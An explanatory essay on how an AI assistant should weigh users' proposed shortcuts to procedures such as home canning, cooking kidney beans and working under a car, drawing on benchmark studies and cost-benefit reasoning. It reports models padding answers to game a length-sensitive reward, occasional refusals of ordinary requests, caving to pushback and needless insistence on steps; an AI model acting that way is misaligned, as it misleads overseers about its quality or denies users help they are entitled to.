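# When an AI assistant should defend its instructions against a user's shortcut

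## Assistants as a source of instructions, and how reliable the instructions are

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers requests in ordinary language. Many people ask assistants for instructions: how to fix a tap, cook a dish or look after a wound. The assistant replies with a list of steps. Often the conversation goes on from there, because the user lacks a tool, is short of time or doubts that one of the steps matters. Conversations like these four are ordinary:

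- The assistant explains how to preserve green beans in jars and tells the user to process the jars in a pressure canner. The user owns no canner and asks, "Can't I just boil them for longer?"
- The assistant tells a user who wants to replace an exhaust clamp to set the car on stands before getting underneath. The user is alone in the garage and answers, "It's only for five minutes, the jack will hold."
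- The assistant gives a chilli recipe in which dried kidney beans soak overnight and boil hard before they go into the slow cooker. The user asks whether the dried beans could go straight into the slow cooker.
- The assistant tells a user to take an antibiotic for the full seven days on the prescription. The user feels fine on day four and wants to stop.

In each case the assistant has given a *procedure*, an ordered set of steps meant to reach a stated goal. The user has proposed a *shortcut*, which drops, shortens, merges or replaces some of those steps. The user's message is also *pushback*, meaning any message that disputes the assistant's answer, with or without a reason. For example, "The jack will hold" gives no reason, while "The manual for my canner gives a shorter time" would give one.

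*Sycophancy* means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. *Caving* means giving up a correct answer under pushback. If the user's message instead leads the assistant from a wrong answer to a right one, that is *self-correction*. Some researchers call caving "regressive sycophancy" and self-correction "progressive sycophancy". *Needless insistence* is the error of defending a step that the user could safely skip.

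An assistant can respond to a proposed shortcut in five ways. It can agree. It can adapt the shortcut, for instance by suggesting canned kidney beans for the slow cooker instead of dried ones. It can explain the risk and leave the choice to the user. It can stand by the step and refuse to endorse the shortcut. Or it can decline to help further with the task. The right response depends on what the step does, the user's reasons, and who would be harmed. It also depends on whether the instructions were correct, since defending a mistaken step doesn't help the user.

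### How developers train an assistant

An assistant runs on a large language model, a program that produces text one fragment at a time. Developers train it in stages. In *pre-training*, the model learns to predict the next fragment of an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and picks up recipes, repair manuals and first-aid advice in the process. Some developers add *midtraining*, a shorter round on more carefully chosen text. Next, in *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate examples of requests with good answers. In *preference training*, people or other models compare answers to the same request, and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind the judges preferred. In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes many attempts without an example to copy, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the well-rewarded attempts more likely. The last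 two overlap because developers often do preference training by reinforcement learning, with rewards from a second model trained to predict the judges' choices.

### How often people ask for instructions

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorted a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations by topic. How-to advice made up 8.5% of the sample, according to a breakdown of the study in *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026). It was the fourth largest of 23 categories, after specific information, editing and tutoring. *How2Everything* estimates that ChatGPT has tens or hundreds of millions of how-to interactions a day.

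The 8.5% probably understates how often people ask for a procedure. The question about the jack would count as how-to advice, but the one about the antibiotic would more likely fall under health, fitness, beauty or self-care (5.7%), and the one about kidney beans under cooking and recipes (0.9%). The three categories add up to about 15%, though many of the health and beauty conversations must concern something other than a set of steps. These figures cover use up to mid-2025. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) still lists practical guidance, the broader heading that includes how-to advice, among the leading uses, and reports more than a billion ChatGPT users.

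### How often a written procedure fails

Checking instructions at this scale is hard because nobody can carry out a thousand procedures to see which ones work. Chang and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, compared procedures written by models with procedures people had published on the web.

The researchers began with 980,000 web pages that a classifier had labelled as tutorials or how-to guides, on 14 topics including food, health, transportation and religion. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 extracted a goal and a list of steps from each page that contained them. Filters then removed procedures with fewer than five steps or more than fifteen, and those that depended on a particular product, clicking through an interface, pure calculation or creative taste. For the rest, GPT-4.1 rewrote the goal to be as specific as possible and listed the materials the steps required. The result was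 351,162 procedures from 189,000 web domains. The researchers set aside 7,000 of these, 500 for each topic, as a test called How2Bench, and kept the others for training.

A model taking the test receives the goal, the materials and the required number of steps, and writes one short sentence per step. A second model, acting as judge, compares the result with the web version and looks for a *critical failure*, meaning an omission, extra action, contradiction, severe vagueness or other departure serious enough to keep the user from reaching the goal or to make the instructions unusable. The scoring method, How2Score, gives the share of procedures in which the judge finds no such failure. Harmless differences do not count, such as a different gift message when the goal is to make a terracotta pot as a gift.

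In one failure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro left a waiting period out of its instructions for selling a share of a jointly owned apartment. The procedure on the web had the seller notify the co-owners and then wait 30 days in case one of them wanted to buy. Gemini's five steps were plausible and included a notary, a letter and a postal receipt, so a seller who followed them would not notice the problem until a co-owner objected.

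In a small review of such errors, Chang and colleagues found that most were of five types: missing actions, missing details such as times and temperatures, wrong values for those details, unsafe or invalid actions, and contradictory steps. For example, a recipe for glazed nuts didn't give the cooking times or say when to take the lid off. Models, mainly the most capable ones, also occasionally refused to answer, which the judge counts as a failure. OpenAI's GPT-5, for instance, declined to give steps for a laboratory method of copying DNA.

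All of this depends on the judge, so the researchers checked it against three paid annotators, who labelled 200 procedures that needed no specialist knowledge. In the pilot rounds, many annotators flagged every difference from the web version or overlooked plain errors because the text read smoothly, and their agreement was only 0.273 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Better instructions and a qualification test raised agreement on whether a procedure had failed to a moderate 0.593, but agreement on where the first failure lay was only 0.307. Agreement on location matters here because a dispute over a shortcut is always about particular steps.

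GPT-5, used as a judge, matched the annotators' majority verdict on 83.0% of the procedures. How2Judge, a small open model that the researchers trained to reproduce GPT-5's verdicts, matched the majority on 80.5%. Agreement among the annotators, measured by leaving each out in turn, ranged from 84.7% to 88.5%, so the automatic judges are slightly worse than a careful layperson. Individual verdicts can look arbitrary. For the DNA procedure, How2Judge failed Gemini for telling the user to run a program "optimized for whole plasmid amplification and nick repair", with no temperatures or times. It passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote "appropriate cycling conditions" and also gave no temperatures or times. Averaging over 7,000 procedures can even out such inconsistencies.

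GPT-5 scored 68% on How2Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 64% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%, while an open model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 30%. Developers have since released much stronger models, and the test required a format that real users do not demand, such as exactly eight steps of one sentence each. The pattern of errors is more likely to last than the scores. Each additional step multiplied GPT-5's odds of producing a failure-free procedure by about 0.85, so five more steps cut those odds by more than half, partly because a longer answer has more places to go wrong. Procedures in electronics and industrial work also failed more often than those in food or education, even after adjustment for length. An assistant therefore has more reason to be confident in its instructions for a short recipe than for a long repair.

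### What training adds, and what it can fake

Chang and colleagues also used their judge, How2Judge, to train two of Alibaba's Qwen 3 models and one of the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 models. Each model made eight attempts at each procedure, How2Judge marked them, and reinforcement learning made the attempts without critical failures more likely. After 1,000 rounds, the Qwen models' scores had risen from 30.3 to 43.5 and from 38.5 to 48.6, and the Olmo model's from 27.3 to 37.9. When GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the same answers, the improvements were 7 to 11 points, so the gains were not specific to How2Judge. The average score on twelve unrelated tests, in areas such as knowledge, mathematics and coding, hardly changed.

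Supervised fine-tuning on the same web procedures did not help models that had already been fine-tuned, and in one case it lowered the score by 8 points. The researchers think this is probably because imitation rewards a model for staying close to one particular text, even though many different texts would get the user to the goal.

Most of the know-how seems to come from pre-training. When Chang and colleagues applied the same recipe to unfinished versions of Olmo 3, reinforcement learning added 3.6 points to a model one tenth of the way through pre-training and 20.3 points to one that had completed it. The skill also didn't come mainly from memorizing particular pages, since including the source pages up to ten times in midtraining raised scores on those procedures by at most 3.3 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.1 points for a 32-billion-parameter model.

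The same experiments revealed a weakness in the reward. In preliminary runs with no control on length, the two Qwen models wrote answers 1.34 and 1.53 times as long as the web versions and scored 54.4 and 67.0, compared with 43.5 and 48.6 in the controlled runs. The larger model, with only 8 billion parameters, came within a point of GPT-5. Chang and colleagues attributed the higher scores to gaming. They had already seen that a wordier rewrite could score higher even when the underlying content stayed the same. Some of the extra words may have been useful, such as a missing temperature, and the comparison cannot separate those from padding.

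Their remedy was a second reward for keeping to a reasonable length. If *r* is the length of the answer divided by the length of the web version, the answer earns the full reward of 1 as long as *r* lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Outside that band it earns

exp(−5 × (|*r* − 1| − 0.2) / 0.8),

which comes to about 0.13 for an answer 1.53 times as long. With this in place, answers stayed close to the length of the originals.

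The number of steps was fixed in these runs, so only the wording could get longer. But if a judge prefers fuller instructions whether or not the extra text is useful, a developer who relies on that judge may well end up with an assistant that is reluctant to let users take any shortcut, and would mistake its needless insistence for thoroughness when reading the scores.

### Writing a procedure and judging a change to it

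How2Bench measures whether a model can write a procedure, but a user who proposes a shortcut needs the model to work out what happens if part of an existing procedure changes. *StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing that. It has five tasks built from 6,885 procedures on the how-to site wikiHow, nearly all from articles co-authored by a subject expert. The researchers also had each model write the whole procedure from the goal alone, and scored the result with their own small judge, StepEval, which uses the same idea of a critical failure. StepEval matched the majority of human annotators on 82.5% of a sample of 200.

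The table gives the results, in per cent, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote the most valid plans of the 12 models, and for Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

| Task | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-step selection | Pick the final step from four candidates | 75.7 | 78.8 |
| Missing-step recovery | Pick the step that fills a marked gap, from four candidates | 73.6 | 78.2 |
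| Incorrect-step detection | Find the one step that comes from another procedure | 66.5 | 71.1 |
| Step reordering | Put shuffled steps back in the original order | 63.0 | 58.7 |
| Next-step generation | Write the next step of a partial procedure | 79.7 | 77.0 |
| Full plan | Write the whole procedure from the goal | 92.1 | 84.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a valid plan 92.1% of the time, but when given a procedure with one step missing, it chose the right step from four candidates only 73.6% of the time (guessing would give 25%). One of the wrong candidates was always the most similar step that Rahmani and colleagues could find in another procedure, often the same action with a different setting or amount. A user who wants to boil the jars for longer is suggesting a similar change. When the researchers swapped in a step from another procedure in the same category, the model failed to spot it a third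 of the time.

These results, along with comparisons between models, suggest that a model can write a sound procedure and still judge a change to it poorly. Gemini 3 Flash wrote fewer valid plans than GPT-5.6 Sol but was better at recovering missing steps and detecting wrong ones. Cohere's Command A Reasoning scored 14.6 points higher than Command A at writing valid plans but 15.2 points lower at recovering a missing step. Because the two are separate models, the reasoning training may not be the cause of these differences.

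The gap between 92.1% and the other scores is hard to interpret, partly because the tasks are scored differently. A full plan passes if the judge finds no critical failure, whatever route it takes to the goal, whereas the selection and ordering tasks allow only one correct answer. This affects ordering most. Someone making a salad can chop the cucumber before or after the tomato, but a model that swaps the two steps loses the point. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered the exact order of 86.8% of two-step procedures and 33.1% of those with nine steps or more, but a measure that gives partial credit fell only from 86.8 to 76.6, so many of its wrong orders were nearly right. The answer key is also imperfect, since human annotators approved 81.5% of a sample of the reference procedures.

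Models may also write better plans for procedures they have already seen. Rahmani and colleagues repeated the tests on 214 wikiHow procedures that appeared in 2026, after most of the models were released. Averaged over all models and settings, and after matching for topic and length, the share of valid plans fell by 16.2 points while missing-step recovery fell by 0.5, so the gap between writing and checking was smaller on the new procedures. Memory of old articles is only one possible explanation, because the new set differed in other ways, such as shorter statements of the goal.

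Model configurations that produced more valid plans also tended to be better at ordering steps and recovering missing ones. Across the 14 configurations, the rank correlation with the share of valid plans was 0.96 for ordering and 0.85 for missing-step recovery, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A good plan is therefore weak evidence that the model that wrote it can tell which change would spoil it.

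None of the five tasks includes a user who proposes anything. The closest comparison is from the data preparation, when the researchers told GPT-4.1 to delete every step the task did not strictly require and to reorder the rest if necessary. The 81.5% approval rate comes from people who compared these edited procedures with the originals. Most of them were not convinced by nearly one edit in five, because it cut a step it should have kept, left in an unnecessary one or put the steps in a bad order. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and newer models would presumably do better, but deciding which steps to cut was evidently not trivial for a capable model, even with nobody pressing it for a particular answer.

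A 92.1% success rate for first answers means that about one plan in thirteen has a critical failure, and failures are more common on long or unfamiliar tasks. The assistant therefore has good reason to stand by a step at first, and to check it again when a user questions it.

Both groups of researchers define a critical failure as one that keeps the user from reaching the goal or makes the instructions unusable, so the 92.1% figure does not mean that 92.1% of plans are safe. A procedure can reach its goal without a *protective step*, one that guards against harm and usually leaves no visible trace when someone omits it. For example, the user can fit the exhaust clamp with the car supported only by a jack. GPT-4.1 had instructions to delete whatever the task did not strictly require, so it may have removed some protective steps from the StepBench references. Chang and colleagues instructed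 it to record in each step what to do, "not why". Whether the user in the garage can do without the stands depends on what the stands are for, and neither test scores a model on knowing that.

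## What a step is for, and what is lost by skipping it

The jack stands are there to catch the car if the jack sinks or tips. Skipping other steps in the repair would cause different problems. The clamp won't hold without the bolts, and the pipe may leak sooner if the user doesn't brush off the rust.

### Five kinds of step

Canning vegetables at home involves every kind of step. The examples in the table come from the *Complete Guide to Home Canning*, the US Department of Agriculture's instructions for preserving food in jars.

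| What the step does | Example from pressure canning | What happens if the user skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the result | Heating the filled jars so that the lids seal as they cool | The jars do not seal, and the user can see it |
| Protects against harm | Letting steam escape for 10 minutes before closing the vent | Trapped air keeps the canner cooler than it should be, and the jars look normal |
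| Improves quality | Heating the food before packing it | The food may discolour in storage |
| Checks an earlier step | Pressing each cooled lid to see whether it springs back | A bad seal, if there is one, goes unnoticed |
| Nothing (redundant) | Sterilizing the empty jars first | No change, because the canner does the job anyway |

A *redundant step* is one whose removal changes neither the result nor the risk. Whether a step is redundant can depend on the rest of the procedure. According to the USDA, cooks don't need to sterilize empty jars if they will later process the filled jars in a pressure canner or in boiling water for at least 10 minutes. Jams and pickles processed for less time do need sterile jars. A cook who cuts the boil from 10 minutes to five therefore makes sterilizing the jars a protective step instead of a redundant one.

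Checks are easy to dismiss because they usually find nothing. An electrician who switches off a breaker and then tests the wires for voltage will nearly always find them dead. The test matters when someone has mislabelled the breakers. Some checks also matter more for errors in one direction. The USDA recommends testing the dial gauges on pressure canners every year, because a gauge that reads too high leads the cook to underheat the food, which may make it unsafe, while a low reading only leads to overcooking.

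### Three questions to ask in order

An assistant can assess a shortcut by asking what the disputed step does, whether the shortcut does the same thing another way, and, if not, how much the shortcut raises the risk. If the step is redundant, the assistant can agree at once, and if the shortcut does the step's job, there is little left to discuss. Asking in this order saves work because only the remaining cases need an estimate of risk, which is the hardest part to get right.

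The user who has no pressure canner wants to make up for the lower heat by boiling the green beans for longer. Pressure canning is meant to kill the spores of *Clostridium botulinum*, a soil bacterium found on most fresh vegetables. The spores are harmless on fresh food because they grow only where there is almost no oxygen. They grow well in a sealed jar of moist, low-acid food at room temperature, and within three or four days of starting to grow they may produce the toxin that causes botulism, a paralysing and sometimes fatal illness.

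Water boils at 212°F (100°C) at sea level, and botulism spores survive that temperature for a long time. A pressure canner reaches 240 to 250°F (116 to 121°C), which kills them in 20 to 100 minutes, depending on the food and the jar. The USDA says this takes 7 to 11 hours in boiling water. So it would be wrong to tell the user that no amount of boiling works, but a user who asks about boiling "for longer" is probably thinking of an extra hour. *Botulism Is Rare Because We Do It Right* (Weisskirch, 2026) points out that the full time is impractical and would turn the food to mush. It would take even longer in the mountains, where water boils at a lower temperature. The CDC's *Home-Canned Foods* tells people not to use a boiling-water canner for low-acid food.

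There are other ways to stop the spores. They can't grow in food with a pH of 4.6 or below, so a cook can safely process properly pickled beans in boiling water, which takes 5 to 85 minutes for acid foods generally. A splash of vinegar may not make the beans acidic enough, so the user needs a tested pickling recipe. Freezing the beans also works because the spores don't grow in the cold. An assistant that knows why the rule requires a pressure canner can offer both options instead of just repeating the rule.

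Bergeron, Latash and colleagues (2019), in *Notes from the Field*, describe a cook in New York who canned frozen peas after her family's freezer broke down. She followed a recipe for peaches, not knowing that peas, unlike peaches, aren't acidic enough to be canned safely in boiling water. She checked the seals correctly, found that one jar had not sealed, and put it in the refrigerator. Official advice allows this for a few days, but only if the food has been through the right process first. The peas went into a potato salad one to two weeks after she canned them. Three women ended up on ventilators and spent between 34 and 54 days in intensive care.

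The seal check would have shown the cook whether air was leaking into the jar, but it could not have detected spores. When a user offers a check as a reason to skip a protective step ("the lids all popped, so they're fine"), the assistant should ask whether the check can detect the hazard. No check in a home kitchen can detect botulism, because people cannot see, smell or taste the toxin, according to the CDC.

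### Soaking and boiling kidney beans

The user wants to skip two steps in the chilli recipe, the overnight soak and the hard boil, which serve different purposes. Raw red kidney beans contain phytohaemagglutinin, a protein that causes severe vomiting one to three hours after a meal. Laboratories measure it by how strongly a sample clumps red blood cells. The *Bad Bug Book*, a US Food and Drug Administration handbook, lists 20,000 to 70,000 units for raw beans and 200 to 400 for fully cooked beans. As few as four or five raw beans can make someone ill.

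Boiling destroys the toxin, but a slow cooker may not. The FDA handbook cites studies in which casseroles in slow cookers often stayed at or below 75°C, and warns that heating beans to 80°C may make them five times as toxic as raw ones. *A Review of the Treatments to Reduce Anti-Nutritional Factors* cites a sevenfold rise after 15 minutes at 80°C. So the slow-cooked beans could be more toxic than raw ones. Some slow cookers do get hotter. *Slow Cookers and Food Safety*, from the US Department of Agriculture's food safety service, gives a general range of 170 to 280°F (77 to 138°C). But the user can't easily tell whether the middle of the pot has boiled for long enough.

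Cooks have more leeway with soaking than with boiling. *Legume lectin phytohemagglutinin reduces transepithelial electrical resistance by counteracting the chaperone function* (Dokladny, Setty and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that an overnight soak cuts the boiling time needed to destroy the toxin from 60 minutes to 30. A user who forgot to soak the beans could therefore boil them longer, but soaking can't replace the boil. Utah State University Extension's *Killer Kidney Beans* also suggests a quick soak, in which the cook boils the beans for two minutes and leaves them to stand for an hour, because this helps keep the skins from splitting.

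Experts disagree on how long to boil the beans. The older edition of the FDA handbook recommends at least 10 minutes, while the agency's later advice, as reported by Ohio State University Extension's *Chow Line*, is 30. Ten minutes at a full boil destroys the toxin, and the other 20 are a margin to make sure the beans reach that temperature and stay there long enough. *Lectin Activity in Commonly Consumed Plant-Based Foods* criticizes the lack of clear guidelines. An assistant can therefore be firm about boiling the beans but should be less firm about the number of minutes. If the user asks whether they have to change the soaking water, the answer is no, because Ohio State University Extension says it isn't necessary for safety.

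### The same shortcut in an oven and a slow cooker

Suppose a user has forgotten to take the chicken out of the freezer and asks whether it really has to thaw first. The answer depends on how they plan to cook it.

Thawing meat before it goes in the oven mainly lets the heat reach the middle within the recipe's usual time, and cooking it longer also heats the middle. USDA FSIS's *The Big Thaw* says that cooking from frozen is safe and takes about 50% longer, so chicken pieces that normally need 40 minutes would need about an hour. Illinois Extension's *Thawing Food* is a little more cautious, recommending smaller cuts and a food thermometer and ruling out large frozen items such as a whole turkey. With those conditions, the assistant should agree to skip thawing rather than insist that this user thaw the chicken overnight.

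Thawing meat before slow cooking it is a protective step. A slow cooker may take several hours to reach a temperature that kills bacteria, even with thawed food. Frozen meat takes longer, so it spends more time between 40 and 140°F (4 and 60°C), where bacteria multiply fast. Adding time at the end doesn't solve the problem. Illinois Extension explains that some bacteria produce toxins that cooking does not destroy, so meat can reach a safe final temperature and still make people ill. The assistant can suggest an oven or an electric pressure cooker instead, since both can cook meat from frozen.

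Meat can be cooked from frozen in an oven but needs to be thawed before it goes in a slow cooker, so a model that has learned only "always thaw meat before cooking" or only "it's fine to cook from frozen" will be confidently wrong about half the time.

### Crushing a tablet

Medicines can have the same problem. Crushing an ordinary painkiller usually changes little except the taste. But an extended-release tablet is built to release its dose slowly, over perhaps 12 or 24 hours. Crushing it can release the whole dose at once, which may leave the patient with no medicine for the rest of the day. With a strong opioid such as OxyContin (extended-release oxycodone), crushing the tablet can be fatal, according to its prescribing information.

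Swallowing the tablet whole therefore controls how fast the drug reaches the blood, which helps separate safe shortcuts from unsafe ones. Toprol-XL, an extended-release medicine for blood pressure, is made of many small pellets that each release the drug slowly. Under its prescribing information, patients may break the tablet in half along the score line, because the pellets stay intact, but may not crush or chew it. Some other extended-release tablets lose their slow release when broken, so the assistant needs the exact product name before it agrees to a shortcut. A user who has trouble swallowing may be able to get a liquid or a different version of the drug, usually taken on a different schedule, and a pharmacist can say which.

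### When a step is worth its cost

The user's offer to spend only five minutes under the car reduces the time in danger, but nothing would hold the car if the jack failed. Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, tells people never to use bricks, blocks or wood in place of proper stands, although these can look as if they would hold the car. GEA's *Mechanics warned of the life-threatening dangers of working under vehicles*, from a British trade body, describes the death of Leslie House, a self-employed engineer, under a Land Rover that had rolled off wooden blocks. A proper vehicle lift would do the job of the stands, but few people have one at home. That leaves the third question, which is how much the risk rises.

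A simple rule compares that rise with the cost of the step. Let *p* be the added chance of harm if the user skips the step, *L* the size of the loss if the harm occurs, and *s* the cost of doing the step in time, money and trouble. The step is worth doing when

*p* × *L* > *s*.

Here *p* is the chance of harm without the step minus the chance with it, so harm that the step wouldn't have prevented doesn't count. Dividing both sides by *L* puts the break-even point at *s* / *L*, and the step is worth taking when *p* is greater than that.

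For example, if a minute of the user's time is worth $0.50 ($30 an hour) and a death counts as a loss of $13 million, a one-minute step is worth taking when it prevents more than about one death per 26 million uses (13,000,000 / 0.50). The $13 million figure is close to the one the US Department of Transportation uses to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. It is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying, and is not a price for any particular person's life.

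Using the stands takes money as well as time. Suppose a pair costs $40 and lasts for 20 jobs, and placing them takes two minutes each time. Counting the time, that comes to $3 a job, so the stands are worth using if they prevent at least one death in about 4.3 million jobs. The ACCC counted around 120 deaths in home car maintenance since 2000, most of them in accidents where someone had lifted or supported the vehicle incorrectly. If stands would save three people a year, Australians would have to get under badly supported cars more than 13 million times a year for the stands not to be worth using. That is about once every two years for each of the country's 27 million people.

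A more plausible guess might be half a million such jobs a year. The average risk would then be about 1 in 170,000, and avoiding it would be worth $78. Even if a five-minute job carried only a tenth of that risk, the stands would be worth $7.80 and cost $3. That discount for a short job may well be too large, since pulling on a rusty clamp could move a car on a jack. Washington State's workplace safety agency, L&I, lists a bakery owner who died under a delivery van when it slipped off its jack. These estimates are imprecise, but the stands would still be worth using if any one of them were off by a factor of two.

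For a check, *p* is the product of several probabilities. Suppose that one time in 100 the user has switched off the wrong breaker, and that touching the live wire would then be fatal one time in 10,000. Both figures are guesses. With them, skipping the voltage test adds a 1 in a million risk of death, so the test is worth $13 and costs perhaps $0.50. If the user picked the wrong breaker only one time in 1,000, the test would still be worth $1.30.

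The cost *s* should be measured against the best safe alternative. Someone who insists on jars of plain beans on a shelf might pay $20 a batch for pressure canning, counting the extra time and a share of the price of the canner. But the user may only want the beans to keep. With room in the freezer, freezing them costs almost nothing, so boiling the jars would save almost nothing and even a tiny risk would be too much.

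The rule also covers steps that protect quality, where the chance of a loss, *p*, is considerable and the loss, *L*, is slight. For example, fruit packed into the jar unheated may discolour within two or three months. Only the user knows how much they mind that, so the assistant can mention it and agree to the shortcut.

### What the rule leaves out

Often nobody knows *p*. *Foodborne Botulism Outbreaks in the United States, 2001–2017* (Lúquez, Edwards and colleagues, 2021) reports 326 confirmed cases, 17 of them fatal (about 5%), with a median of 19 cases a year. Weisskirch argues that the count is low because safe methods work, so a user can't show that the danger is negligible by dividing 19 by the number of Americans who can food at home. The relevant risk is per batch, among people who can low-acid food by boiling it, and nobody counts those batches.

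When an estimate is this uncertain, the higher possible values matter most. If *p* is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100 million, the average is about 1 in 20,000, which is half the higher value but 5,000 times the lower one. When the assistant is unsure, this favours keeping protective steps that take little effort.

The same reasoning can justify far too many precautions, though. With a break-even point of 1 in 26 million, almost any one-minute precaution seems justified if the assistant can imagine a death it might prevent. An assistant that worked this way would add twenty precautions to every job and defend them all, and a user facing twenty extra minutes of work might skip the one that matters. So before defending a step as protective, the assistant should be able to describe how skipping it would cause harm, as with the spores or the slipping jack, and have some evidence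 that this happens. If a user wanted to skip sterilizing jars before pressure canning, the assistant would have neither an explanation of the harm nor evidence for it.

The rule also treats every loss as a sum of money, although some losses are much harder to undo than others. According to the FDA, people who have eaten undercooked kidney beans usually recover within hours. Botulism antitoxin can stop the paralysis from spreading but can't reverse it, so patients may need a ventilator for weeks or months while their nerves recover. A user whose shortcut does reversible harm can also learn from it and do better next time, which is impossible if the harm is fatal.

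Protective steps can back each other up, so judging them one at a time is misleading. The CDC recommends boiling home-canned vegetables for 10 minutes before eating them, because this destroys any toxin. A user might conclude that they can skip the pressure canner, but then safety would depend on someone remembering to boil the food every time they open a jar. *Large Outbreak of Botulism Associated with a Church Potluck Meal* (McCarty, Angelo and colleagues, 2015) describes an outbreak in Ohio in which neither step was taken. An attendee had canned potatoes in boiling water and used them in a salad without heating them again. Of the 77 people who ate the food at the meal, 29 fell ill and one died. The rule also leaves out who bears the loss, and these guests had not agreed to take any risk.

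### Why people misjudge steps in both directions

Experience is a poor guide to whether a protective step is needed, because skipping it usually does no harm. Weisskirch quotes a common defence of unsafe canning: "My grandmother did it this way for fifty years and nobody died." Suppose the grandmother boiled ten batches a year, 500 in all, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of poisoning someone. The chance that nobody was poisoned would be 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61%. Most grandmothers who canned this way would therefore never poison anyone, and their grandchildren would sincerely recommend the method.

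Five hundred good batches rule out, with 95% confidence, a risk of more than about 1 in 170 per batch. But if a case of botulism has a 5% chance of killing someone, the expected loss from deaths alone is $650,000, so pressure canning at $20 a batch breaks even at a risk of 1 in 32,500. The grandmother's record would have to be nearly 200 times as long to rule out a risk that high. In New York, other vegetables from the same batch as the poisonous peas tested negative, so a family that had opened those jars first would have had no warning. Skill doesn't make up for this lack of feedback either. The ACCC says that the people who died under their cars included experienced mechanics.

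In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes a case in which the harm from skipping steps takes years to appear. Bitter cassava, a starchy root eaten as a staple in much of the tropics, releases cyanide. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, separate the fibre and starch from the liquid, boil the liquid to make a drink, and leave the rest for two more days before baking it. Just boiling the roots would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness, but it would leave enough cyanide to cause chronic poisoning, which can damage the thyroid and nerves.

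Henrich imagines a Tukanoan mother who decides that the purpose of processing cassava is to remove its bitterness. She drops some of the steps, finds that the cassava still tastes fine, and has more time for her children. Years later her family falls ill, and she has little reason to connect the illness with the cooking. Her experiment was sensible, but she was wrong about what the steps were for, so she tested for the wrong thing. Henrich points out that the Portuguese took cassava to West Africa in the seventeenth century without the processing methods, and that chronic cyanide poisoning is still a health problem in Africa.

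The story supports a narrower claim than the general trust in inherited procedures it is sometimes used to justify. A procedure can also accumulate steps that do nothing, and people tend to copy those too. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten tested this in *Causal Knowledge and Imitation/Emulation Switching* (2005) with young chimpanzees and with children aged three and four. An adult first poked a stick into a hole in the top of a box, where a barrier stopped it from reaching anything, and then used the stick to get a reward out through an opening at the front.

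When the box was opaque, chimpanzees and children both tended to copy the whole sequence. When it was transparent and they could see the barrier, the chimpanzees mostly left out the useless poking, while the children kept doing it. In later experiments, Derek Lyons, Andrew Young and Frank Keil found that children kept copying useless actions even after an adult told them to do only what was necessary (*The Hidden Structure of Overimitation*, 2007). Researchers disagree about whether the children believe the actions have an effect or are following what looks like a social convention. Either way, the fact that many people perform a step, or that many recipes include it, is weak evidence that it does anything, and an assistant that learned its recipes from the web has mostly learned what people do.

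Useless steps also survive because people rarely think of removing things. In *People Systematically Overlook Subtractive Changes* (2021), Gabrielle Adams, Benjamin Converse and colleagues gave 197 people a Lego structure whose roof rested on a single block in one corner. They offered each person a dollar for making it stable enough to hold a brick above a toy figure, minus ten cents for each piece added. The cheapest solution was to remove the corner block so that the roof sat flat on the layer below. Among participants told only about the cost of adding pieces, 41% removed a piece, compared with 61% of those also told that removing pieces was free.

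The reminder contained almost no new information, since nobody had said that removing pieces cost anything. It seems to have worked by bringing the option to mind. The researchers also looked at 651 suggestions that people at a university sent to its incoming president, and only 11% involved removing something. The same habit would make instructions longer, because someone who finds a problem in them will tend to add a step or a warning and leave the old ones in place.

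Language models can show the same bias. *More is More* (Santagata and De Nobili, 2024) tested several models on tasks that they could solve by adding or by removing something. Meta's Llama 3.1 added letters 97.85% of the time when it had to turn a string into a palindrome. In a Lego task, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo chose to add a brick to a tower 76.38% of the time. Those models are now old, and making palindromes is very different from repairing a car, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a current assistant would edit a procedure. They are still a reason to ask it directly which steps could be removed. A user who writes "Do I really need to do this?" is asking that, and gives the assistant much the same reminder that helped people with the Lego roof.

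## When a user's objection should change the assistant's mind

When a user questions a step, the assistant has a reason to check it again, even if the user knows nothing about the subject. Some users also provide information the assistant lacked, while others only apply pressure. Users often do both in the same sentence, so the assistant has to separate the new information from the pressure before deciding how much to change its instructions.

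### Facts, arguments and insistence

A new fact can change which instructions are right. If the user making chilli mentions that the kidney beans are canned, the beans can go straight into the slow cooker because the factory has already cooked them. If the user with the exhaust clamp can borrow a workshop lift, they don't need the stands. A doctor's diagnosis or a local rule can also change the instructions, though not always in the user's favour. If someone who wants to skip the voltage test mentions that only a licensed electrician may do the wiring where they live, they should not do the job at all.

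The assistant can check each step of a user's argument without knowing who the user is, and it should agree if every step holds. Suppose the user with the green beans writes, "My pressure cooker reaches 250°F, the same as a canner, so the canner's times should work." The temperature may well be right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the official times also count on the heat that jars absorb while a large canner warms up and cools down. A small cooker does both faster, so the USDA advises against canning in small pressure cookers.

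Bare insistence ("It'll be fine", "Are you sure?") tells the assistant only that the user disagrees.

### How far each should move the assistant

Bayes' rule gives the size of a reasonable change of mind. In its odds form, it is

odds after the message = odds before the message × likelihood ratio.

Odds of 9 to 1 that a step is needed equal a probability of 90%. The likelihood ratio is the chance of getting the user's message if the step is needed, divided by the chance of getting it if the step is not needed. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

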